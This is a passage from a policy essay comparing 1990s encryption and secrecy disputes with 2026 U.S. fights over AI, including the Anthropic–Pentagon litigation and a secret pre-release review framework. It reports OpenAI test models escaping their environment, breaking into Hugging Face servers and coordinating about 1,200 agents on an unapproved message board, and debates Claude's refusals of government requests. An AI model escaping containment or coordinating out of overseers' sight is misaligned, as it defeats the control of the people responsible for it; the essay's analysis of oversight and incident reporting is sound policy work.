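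A larger weakness than the one Blaze discovered was that nobody had to buy a Clipper phone. A criminal could choose another product or encrypt a message with other software first. To make the spare keys useful, the government would have had to ban the alternatives, which Clinton's officials said they did not intend to do. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore told Representative Maria Cantwell, who had proposed freeing software exports, that the administration would look at other approaches for computer networks. She withdrew her proposal.

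Export law gave officials another way to discourage strong encryption. The State Department classed encryption as a munition, and from 1992 companies could easily export mass-market programs only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the key to one message from Netscape's export browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list in 1996. He also let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years, but only if they promised to develop products with spare keys.

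### How lost sales built a coalition

Foreign banks had little reason to buy encryption that American spies could break. The software company Lotus ran into this problem with its office program Notes. To export a version with 64-bit keys, Lotus gave the NSA a way to recover 24 of the bits, leaving the agency only 40 to guess. This caused a scandal in Sweden in 1997, when the press reported that politicians and officials there relied on the program.

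The export limits affected Americans too, because some companies found it expensive to keep a strong version for the United States and a weak one for everybody else, and sold the weak version everywhere. Privacy campaigners who cared nothing about Netscape's revenue therefore wanted the same change in the law as Netscape did. The companies' money and local jobs got the attention of members of Congress, while the civil-liberties groups gave the campaign a public cause that was more attractive than software profits.

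The size of the companies' losses is uncertain. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group sympathetic to industry, estimated in 1998 that the limits would cost the American economy between about $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, gave a much more cautious estimate of at least a few hundred million dollars a year in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

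Congress had asked for the Council's report, and 13 of the 16 committee members who wrote it received security clearances. The committee concluded that people could debate encryption policy adequately without secret information. It opposed any law against encryption within the United States and wanted companies to be able to export 56-bit products easily. It also argued that strong encryption improves security by protecting banks, power companies and trade secrets from foreign spies. It thought the government should experiment with spare keys for its own communications before pressing anyone else to use them.

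In 1997 a House bill to loosen export controls on encryption went to five committees. The Judiciary, International Relations and Commerce committees supported looser rules, while the National Security and Intelligence committees rewrote the bill to tighten them. No version became law. The split among the committees fits Baumgartner and Jones's theory that a policy's fate depends partly on who has authority over it.

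### Whether commerce alone won

In September 1999 the administration agreed to loosen export controls on encryption, and it issued the new rules in January 2000. Companies could export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a single technical review, and could also sell retail products to foreign governments. They still could not export to embargoed countries. Officials dropped their demand for spare keys but kept the right to inspect products, which the companies accepted.

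People often describe this as a victory for Silicon Valley's commercial interests over the security agencies. The timing supports that view, since Gore was preparing to run for president and more than 250 House members had sponsored a new version of the export bill, but two other things had also changed.

The export controls on encryption were also challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written an encryption program as a graduate student, and the State Department told him he needed an arms licence to publish it. In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled, by two votes to one, that the licensing system violated his freedom of speech. Four months later, officials announced that they would relax the controls. The ruling was not secure, because the court agreed to reconsider it and judges in Washington and Ohio had sided with the government in similar cases.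 It also concerned source code, the text that programmers write, whereas the big exporters mostly sold finished programs, so the litigation cannot easily explain why officials freed commercial sales. It may well explain why the new rules let people publish source code on the internet after notifying the government, a change that mattered little to the exporters.

The other change was the availability of encryption abroad. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries in 1999, at least 167 of them strong. Foreign availability is partly a commercial argument, because an American company loses a sale only if the customer can buy elsewhere. It is also a security argument, much like the one the "run faster" camp made, so an official who cared only about security could have reached the same decision as one who cared only about exports.

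The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 offers a rough test of how much the companies mattered. At the FBI's request, and despite objections from civil-liberties groups, Congress required telephone companies to build their networks so that police could carry out wiretaps. It authorised $500 million to help pay for the changes. The justification was much the same as for Clipper. But telephone companies served customers at home and were unlikely to lose them to foreign rivals, and the law did not make them decrypt messages that customers had encrypted themselves. Commercial losses were therefore probably necessary to defeat Clipper's spare keys, though the courts and foreign products affected the terms of the defeat.

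Officials still wanted access after 2000. In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would remove the protections on a dead terrorist's iPhone, including the limit on wrong passcode guesses. Apple refused, arguing that the same software would endanger other customers. The FBI dropped the case the following month, after paying an outside party for another way to unlock the phone.

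### Buying the pictures instead

A 1992 law let private companies sell detailed satellite photographs if the Commerce Department licensed them. Clinton's 1994 policy added a condition, usually called shutter control. If national security or foreign policy required it, the government could order a company to temporarily stop collecting or selling images of an area. Companies accepted the condition because they could not launch without a licence. News organisations objected that it let officials censor pictures before anyone published them.

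The government's first real occasion to use shutter control came in October 2001, when American forces attacked the Taliban in Afghanistan. Space Imaging's Ikonos satellite could show objects one metre across. The government bought the company's images instead of invoking shutter control. The Pentagon's mapping agency paid about $1.9 million for exclusive rights to images of the area for a month, and then extended the deal into December.

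The purchase kept the pictures from journalists and aid agencies as effectively as an order would have, and the commercial setting made the restriction easier. Space Imaging had no reason to sue, because the purchase brought it revenue, while an order would have cost it sales. News organisations would also have found a purchase harder to challenge as censorship, since any customer may buy exclusive rights. Officials also did not have to explain publicly why the images were dangerous.

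The method worked because only one company sold images that sharp. The government could not cheaply buy out dozens of suppliers, some of them foreign. In 2020 the Commerce Department largely exempted American satellites from shutter control if their images were no better than those available from other sources. Officials had earlier accepted a similar argument about encryption, based on the availability of foreign products.

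### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government was already using AI models and wanted to override the maker's limits on their use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets by itself.

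In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would name it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March.

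The government's first argument is that people accountable for military policy should make it. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws on war and surveillance, and commanders answer for what their forces do, but Anthropic's executives are unelected. A contract for all lawful uses leaves every legal limit in place, so the government argues that a company insisting on further limits is making military policy without being accountable for the results. If every supplier did the same, officers would have to know which operations each program permitted.

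Officials also worried about relying on Claude in the field. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of values as well as instructions, and the model can refuse a request. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Then an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. A tool that might refuse a request halfway through a battle, or whose supplier might object, is much harder for a commander to plan around than one that lacks some ability.

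Michael added that nobody can see everything a large model has learned, so a supplier could change the next version without the Pentagon noticing. Judge Neomi Rao took up the point at a May hearing, calling the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Anthropic based its case partly on its knowledge of Claude, which Amodei told the Pentagon was not reliable enough to kill people without human control. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to obey the law was not enough, because AI makes things possible that lawmakers never considered when they wrote it. The two restrictions were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing, because once it had delivered a model, it could not read the Pentagon's requests, alter the model or switch it off. The Pentagon and its cloud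 suppliers tested each new version before using it. Officials who disliked the terms could buy from another company, and Amodei offered to help them switch.

The company also said the government was punishing it for publicly criticising the Pentagon. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

### Two courts, two answers

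Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because Hegseth relied on two laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly every claim. On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

| Question | California, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 2026 |
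|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage does the law cover? | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Did Anthropic's limits make it a supply chain risk? | No, because openly stated contract terms are not sabotage | Yes, because the limits might stop Claude from working as the Pentagon intended |
| Did the government punish the company for its speech? | Yes | No, it reacted to the refusal of a contract term |
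| Did the company get a fair chance to respond? | No, it should have had one before the penalty | Yes, the Pentagon notified it promptly and heard its objections afterwards |

The wording of the laws explains part of the conflict. Lin applied a 2010 law that Congress passed out of concern about attacks through foreign suppliers, and it is difficult to call an American contractor an adversary for bargaining stubbornly. The 2018 law before the D.C. Circuit covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Lin's case was also broader, covering Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors as well as the formal designation. The government conceded that the contractor ban had no basis in law.

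The judges also understood the same events differently. Katsas counted refusals by Claude as evidence of risk. Lin pointed out that in one case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff were using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and that Anthropic helped fix the problem. Katsas wrote that the quarrel over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin noted that before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to that use.

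Lin thought the security reason was a pretext. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to the country. The threat is weaker evidence of a pretext than the other two events, because a product can be essential and still carry restrictions that make it risky to depend on. An order to supply it without those restrictions would secure the supply and remove the risk. Michael's email is harder to reconcile with a real security concern, since officials rarely seek a new contract with a company they expect to sabotage them.

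Lin also made a strong point about the remedy. The government told her that Anthropic could have secretly altered a model to suit its own moral views even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. If so, accepting them would not have removed the danger officials described. This does not resolve the D.C. Circuit's concern, which was partly about values Anthropic openly trains into Claude, but it suggests the contract was a poor way to address that concern.

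Both courts left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, and it could have ended the contract in the ordinary way. Instead, it used a law that is rarely invoked, as the legal blog Notice & Comment points out. Anthropic would have lost one customer if the Pentagon had only cancelled the contract, but the designation also keeps it out of other contractors' work. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

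Anthropic's supporters resembled the coalition against the Clipper chip. The American Civil Liberties Union, retired officers, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs on its side in the D.C. Circuit, while one brief supported the government. The trade associations feared for their own members' contracts. Yet the coalition lost in Washington, possibly because the government was now the customer and could turn to other suppliers. In the 1990s, the government's position had been weaker because foreign customers could buy encryption from foreign companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Competition between suppliers can therefore let a state get around a company's limits without a law compelling the company.

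The government's position was weaker where Anthropic had something its rivals lacked. Within two months of the designation, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the September decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin ruled against Trump's wider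 ban and the rule that contractors must avoid Anthropic altogether.

### The June 2026 memorandum

While the cases were pending, Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, applies to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that run national security systems. These agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system they depend on, disable it, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy, including subcontractors. They can grant exceptions for up to a year.

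Much depends on what counts as preventing use. On the evidence before Lin, Anthropic could not disable or alter a model after delivering it, so it might have complied with a rule about technical control. A clause that forbids some uses does not physically stop anyone, but an official could still treat it as an attempt to prevent them. Klare reads the memorandum that way, as an instruction to end arrangements that include unauthorised conditions from companies. Values that a developer trains into a model are an even harder case, because a refusal prevents the use even though nobody at the company intervenes.

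Trump also ordered agencies to avoid depending on a single supplier. Having several suppliers protects agencies against a refusal like Anthropic's more reliably than a contract clause can, and it gives companies less bargaining power. It also makes commercial sense, since any large buyer prefers to have several sellers.

The memorandum bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and keeps commanders responsible for what their systems do. The surveillance ban is narrower than Anthropic's restriction, which covered mass surveillance of Americans even where the law might permit it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, dismissed the memorandum's promises about rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

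The government's argument that public law should set the limits is strongest for limits in a statute or the Constitution, which a president cannot change alone, and weaker for limits that are only policy. The memorandum cancelled Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its accompanying guidance, which had listed uses that agencies could not pursue. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, which could radically change the American approach, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). If a supplier gave up its own restriction in reliance on such a policy, the government might later cancel the policy too.

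### Inspecting a model and removing its limits

Trump put rigorous testing of AI systems and the rule against company control in the same paragraph of the memorandum, and the same reason supports both. On this view, commanders need to know how a model behaves and be able to control it if soldiers' lives depend on it, so a hidden flaw and a refusal to follow a lawful order are the same kind of failure.

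A company's limits on military use of its model may come from testing. Suppose evaluators find that a model mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in 1 case out of 200. It would make about 50 such mistakes in a campaign where it examined 10,000 civilian vehicles. The developer may conclude that nobody should let the model fire by itself. A commander may reply that tired soldiers would make 80 mistakes. Inspectors can establish the model's error rate, and perhaps the soldiers', but they cannot settle whether the developer or the commander has the right to decide.

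When the stated reason for AI dominance is security, political support for a developer's safeguards depends on where officials see the threat. Officials who fear the model will want its safeguards to stay and may welcome a cautious developer, while those who fear the developer will see its safeguards as a way for outsiders to interfere. Officials held both views in the same week of June 2026. On 2 June Trump set up the voluntary review of models that hackers might misuse, and three days later he told agencies to make sure developers could not restrict the government.

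A commercial rationale for AI dominance would have pointed to a simpler outcome in the dispute with Anthropic, with the government buying from a competitor if it disliked the company's terms. It would also have given officials a reason to worry that foreign customers might hesitate to buy American models if they thought Washington could remove the protections. Nvidia appealed to that fear when it compared location checks on chips to the Clipper chip. But the commercial rationale offers little help to a company whose competitors will accept the buyer's terms.

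Letting the government inspect a model is also close in practice to letting it override the model's safeguards. A military user who objects to refusals would want much the same version, without safeguards, that CAISI's evaluators receive. The agreement between the company and the testing agency keeps that version in the laboratory, so a developer that distrusts the government has a reason to withhold it. Three developers nevertheless signed agreements with CAISI two months after the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. They may have trusted CAISI to respect the terms, or they may have worried that the government would act against them too if they refused.

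## Secrecy

Governments and companies keep information about AI secret under different laws. A government classifies information when officials judge that its release would damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it, and a cleared person who reveals it can go to prison. A company relies on trade secrets, which are facts that have commercial value because competitors do not know them. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable care to hide it, and it does not protect the owner against a competitor who makes the same discovery independently.

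The security rationale favours classification, because adversaries can read anything that is public. The commercial rationale favours trade secrets, which let a company hide its methods from competitors while still selling the product. The two rationales can support each other. In Order 14409, the White House made it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, which treats a company's secrets as a national asset.

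Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company keeps information secret mainly for competition or for safety. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and hardware, citing both reasons. Either way, researchers outside the company could not check its choices.

### Nuclear data that was secret from creation

In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon proposed a law to put atomic energy under civilian control. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke the following February while the Senate was considering the bill. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the nuclear secrecy history blog Restricted Data, dates the addition of a severe secrecy clause to April 1946. The House then required FBI investigations of every employee with access to the secret data.

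The clause covered data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. This data was secret unless officials decided to release it. Lawyers came to call the data "born secret" because officials believed the restriction applied as soon as anyone had the idea, even a scientist who had never worked for the government. This went much further than trade-secret law, which does not restrict people who discover the information independently.

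Scientists who had campaigned for civilian control got it, but the law also imposed secrecy, and the British, who had helped build the first bombs, lost access to American work. The law damaged relations with a close ally and may have delayed the British bomb, but Britain still tested one in 1952.

Secrecy about power generation also stood in the way of a private nuclear industry. In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under licence, and the Atomic Energy Commission began giving cleared engineers the data they needed. Officials later published much of what they knew about reactors but kept weapon designs secret. Another motive for loosening secrecy was President Dwight Eisenhower's hope of winning influence abroad by sharing peaceful nuclear technology. FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the rules, notes that the 1954 law also distinguished a second type of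 secret, later called Formerly Restricted Data. It mostly covers the military use of weapons, such as their numbers and locations.

Officials still withheld information about accident risks after the opening. In the mid-1960s, the commission's scientists updated a 1957 study of the worst accident a reactor might have and found that it could do far more harm than they had estimated, partly because reactors had become larger. The results contained no weapon secrets, but officials wanted the industry to grow and feared the effect on public opinion. They did not release the results to the public, including people who lived near the reactors, until 1973.

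The courts have never settled whether the government may keep a private person's own idea secret. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which its writer had pieced together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Congress has barely changed the legal definition of secret nuclear data since 1946.

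### Papers on cryptography and the rule for universities

By the late 1970s university researchers were making discoveries in cryptography that the National Security Agency (NSA) had expected to keep to itself. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that publishing such work might break arms-export law. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors' patent applications, then withdrew them after a public outcry. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a House committee report, covers the disputes over inventions, cryptography and nuclear data together.

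In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended a compromise in which researchers would voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes and an advisory committee would hear disagreements, but the author could still publish. George Davida, a member of the group who had received one of the secrecy orders, dissented. Many researchers took part, the NSA objected to few papers, and the practice gradually faded. It was still unclear whether the government could have required researchers to submit their papers when Daniel Bernstein sued over his encryption program in the 1990s.

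The review that Trump ordered in June 2026 resembles this arrangement because it is voluntary and the NSA has a leading role. But the study group published its recommendations, so a researcher could read the terms before deciding whether to take part.

In 1982 the Pentagon blocked about 100 papers at an engineering conference in San Diego, arguing that Soviet scientists might learn from them. A National Academy of Sciences panel then concluded that openness did more for American security than restrictions on universities would. President Ronald Reagan largely accepted this in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which he signed in September 1985. Under the directive, officials could restrict the results of federally funded basic research only by classifying them, unless a statute provided otherwise.

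Universities accepted the rule because it let them know in advance which work they could publish. Officials kept the power to classify, and President George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed the directive after the attacks of September 2001. But the directive does not help much with advanced AI. Companies now build the leading models with their own money, and Reagan excluded industrial development and proprietary research, whose results companies ordinarily keep secret.

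### The unpublished testing framework

Order 14409 required a classified test of hacking ability and a classified threshold for deciding which models the review covers. Officials are to share the results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Lawyers at Ropes & Gray pointed out that a company may not know in advance whether its model is covered, and that the criteria are not subject to the public comment that usually precedes a federal standard.

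Trump did not order officials to classify the framework, which sets out the terms of the review. They finished it by the deadline of 1 August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A White House official conceded that it was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

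Most of what outsiders know comes from people who described those meetings to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models, which the public cannot download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. Various officials, rather than a single agency, will review the models, store them in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who uses them.

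Officials also encouraged companies to submit models shortly before release instead of submitting early versions. This means the government doesn't receive unfinished models, but some dangers appear before a model is ready for release. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

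The rules matter even to companies that might prefer not to volunteer. On 12 June, ten days after Trump ruled out mandatory licences in Order 14409, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used export-control law against Anthropic. Within ninety minutes Anthropic suspended worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a nonprofit's lawsuit seeking the framework. Officials first restored Mythos 5 only to "trusted partners", whom they did not name, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Export-control law let them stop a release, a power the order did not give them, and no published rule explains when they might use it again.

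Protect Democracy requested the White House's framework for reviewing AI before release under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued in September. The first release was 132 pages, almost all of it blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists them.

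| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Framework dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged internal advice |
| Draft executive order dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June to September 2026 | 46 | National security; the same cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

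The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. If the official was right in August that the framework was unclassified, somebody must have classified it later for the exemption to apply. By early November, no court had ruled on the refusal.

Officials treated the names of the trusted partners as both a state secret and a business secret, because the names came from companies' confidential customer lists. There may also be a good security reason for secrecy, since a list of companies with early access would show a thief where to look for the model. But early access also helps a company protect its systems, or sell protection to others, before its competitors can. Without the names, outsiders can't tell whether officials chose partners for their importance to the country or for their political connections.

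On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. They included the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, which seldom agree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and its co-signers accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts, but they wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They argued that sharing these only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, a point Stan (2026) also made in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. They also suggested that public discussion would help the United States keep its lead in the race with China.

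### How much secrecy the tests need

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed hacking benchmarks could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. Secret tests are also harder to cheat on. A developer that has seen the questions may train its model in ways that raise or lower its score, which then reveals little about what the model could do in a real attack.

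A secret test is harder to correct. Suppose a benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, 20 of which are impossible because of mistakes, and officials review any model that solves at least 70. A model that solves 60 of the 80 working tasks has solved 75 percent of them, but it escapes review because it scores only 60. Researchers often find such mistakes in public benchmarks by running them. Only people with security clearances can find them in a classified benchmark, and those people may work for the agency that wrote it.

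Officials could reduce this problem by giving a few independent experts clearances, as the government did for most of the committee that studied encryption policy in the 1990s. The experts could publish their judgment of the test without revealing its questions. People who distrust the government's choice of experts would not be satisfied, but this would be better than having no independent check.

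The reasons for hiding the terms of the review are much weaker than the reasons for hiding the benchmark. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that officials might need to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Publishing the rules on how long officials may keep a model, or who may appeal a decision, would not help anyone write a virus. Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document is still changing, but other agencies routinely publish draft rules.

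Foreign governments face the same uncertainty as the public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether any of them could be a trusted partner. An ally whose hospitals and banks use American models would want to know whether it will get access to a dangerous model in time to repair its systems. If it cannot find out, it has more reason to develop its own models or demand its own tests, which would hurt American exports and security cooperation.

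Secrecy helps win the companies' consent. The order promises confidentiality and protection for intellectual property. *New AI Executive Order*, an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, calls these promises critical for developers worried about further disclosure. Trump needs the companies' consent because the review is voluntary, but he does not need the consent of the 28 organisations. He may need Congress for another part of the order, a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE for sharing reports of software flaws. Officials launched it in July without naming the companies involved or publishing the terms. It depends on legal protections for companies that share such information, which Congress has lately extended only for short periods. Each renewal gives members who dislike the secrecy a chance to ask for the terms.

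### Open models and the Chinese exception

The commercial rationale sometimes favours openness over company secrecy. A company may publish a model's weights to attract users who later buy its other services, or to weaken a competitor that charges for a similar model. In the AI Action Plan, Trump's officials supported open models partly for commercial reasons.

The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. This exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because a review before release would be most valuable for them. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards if it turns out to be dangerous, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. The Daily Signal reported that officials were considering whether to include open models.

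Because the framework excludes open models, it also leaves out the leading Chinese ones, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for these models. The framework relies on companies that want good relations with the US government, and a Chinese developer has little reason to submit a model to the NSA. Officials have considered other measures, including officially warning against Chinese models, sanctioning their developers, and making American companies that host the models liable for security breaches.

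Some experts fear that the exemption will help Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted that many of the best open models are Chinese and thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed American companies dominating the market. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised Biden's White House, expected the exemption to help Chinese open models. The effect is probably small as long as a review takes 30 days or less and covers few models. A longer or mandatory review would give American customers more reason to choose a Chinese model they could download immediately.

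### Keeping the weights from thieves

Both rationales support protecting the weights of a closed model. A thief gets a product that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The thief can also remove the safeguards with a little more training, and run the model where neither the developer nor the police can monitor it.

A model's weights are valuable, but the files are small. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a developer limits the data leaving its computers to 10 megabits per second, a hacker would need more than nine days to send them out, during which the security team might notice. An employee who could attach a fast drive would need less than 20 minutes. In 2024, researchers at RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five levels of protection, the highest meant to withstand the most capable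 governments.

A government review creates another copy of the model to protect, which is one reason the framework includes secure storage and access logs. The review could also make theft less likely if the NSA tells companies what it knows about foreign hackers. But a rival can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, and Trump's officials have accused Chinese companies of doing this with American models. Secrecy cannot entirely prevent distillation, because a company that sells access to a model has to let customers see the answers.

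Keeping a model's weights secret hinders outside testers less than other kinds of secrecy do. Without the weights, testers can still ask a model to help write a virus and see whether it does. Researchers who study a model's internal workings do need the weights, so they often have to use open models, which may behave differently from the strongest closed ones.

### Proposals for a secret national project

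Some people think companies will never protect advanced AI well enough and that the government should take over. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the government would eventually bring the leading developers into a single project, with researchers working in secure facilities. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire artificial general intelligence. A state project would extend classification from tests and thresholds to the models and the research behind them.

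The proposal follows from a strong security rationale. If the first country to build such a system might gain a lasting advantage, theft could take away that advantage, and commercial release would help adversaries catch up. A single project might also spend more time on safety, because it would have no domestic competitors.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and the balance of power, disputes that the United States could safely pursue AI dominance through a secret project. The huge data centres it needed would be hard to hide, and China might sabotage the project or hurry its own work. Critics argue that China would know what to attack if the secrecy failed, and might assume the worst even if it held. In 2024, the research group Forethought also objected that a single project would concentrate power in a few people's hands, and that its secrecy would make abuses harder to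 detect.

The commercial rationale also weighs against a national project. American companies lead partly because they can raise money by selling their models, hire researchers from all over the world and learn from millions of customers. A classified project would limit all three. The Manhattan Project did not face this problem because atomic bombs had no commercial market. Trump's officials have so far preferred to let companies build the models and to ask for early access, which requires much less money and no new law.

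Secrecy might also weaken the project's own safety work. In the nuclear programme, only scientists with clearances could check one another's calculations. An AI project would face harder questions, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well afterwards, and researchers do not yet agree on how to answer them. People are more likely to find a mistaken method before anyone relies on it if outsiders can criticise the work.

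### Test reports and incident reports

State and company secrecy make different parts of safety work harder.

| Practice | Obstacle from state secrecy | Obstacle from company secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Published test reports | Officials withhold the questions, the threshold and perhaps the results | Companies choose which results to publish and leave out details of training |
| Independent testing | Testers need clearances | Testers need the company's permission and may have to sign confidentiality agreements |
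| Incident reporting | Warnings may reach only cleared or favoured companies | Companies fear lawsuits, lost customers and help to competitors |
| Sharing research on safeguards | Classification can stop publication | Companies may keep useful methods for themselves |

The obstacles on the company side are easier to remove because a company can decide to publish. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI released a 37-page report on the Hugging Face break-in, explaining why its safeguards had failed. It had invited two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They studied about 1,300 records of the models' activity and found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unapproved message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Protect Democracy contrasts this openness with the government's silence, and argues that the people now working on such failures cannot find out whether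 the federal review tests for them.

The comparison is somewhat too favorable to OpenAI. The company had little chance of hiding the incident, because Hugging Face already knew that somebody had broken into its servers. OpenAI also decided whom to invite. A developer whose model misbehaves entirely inside its own systems has much less reason to tell anyone.

A law can limit company secrecy without abolishing it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish reports on their new models and tell the state about serious incidents. They may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger national security from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it. The state keeps individual incident reports confidential and is due to publish anonymous summaries from 2027. Such a rule is vulnerable, as Trump's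 December 2025 order against state AI laws shows, although an order alone cannot repeal a state's law.

Some confidentiality makes incident reporting easier. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers, removed their names and published what happened. Pilots report mistakes partly because the aviation regulator generally will not punish them for unintentional violations they report. An AI scheme could protect the reporter in the same way and still publish the failure. AI reports would be harder to make anonymous, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and a careful reader could often guess which one had the accident.

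## Whether the stated reason changes public and legislative support

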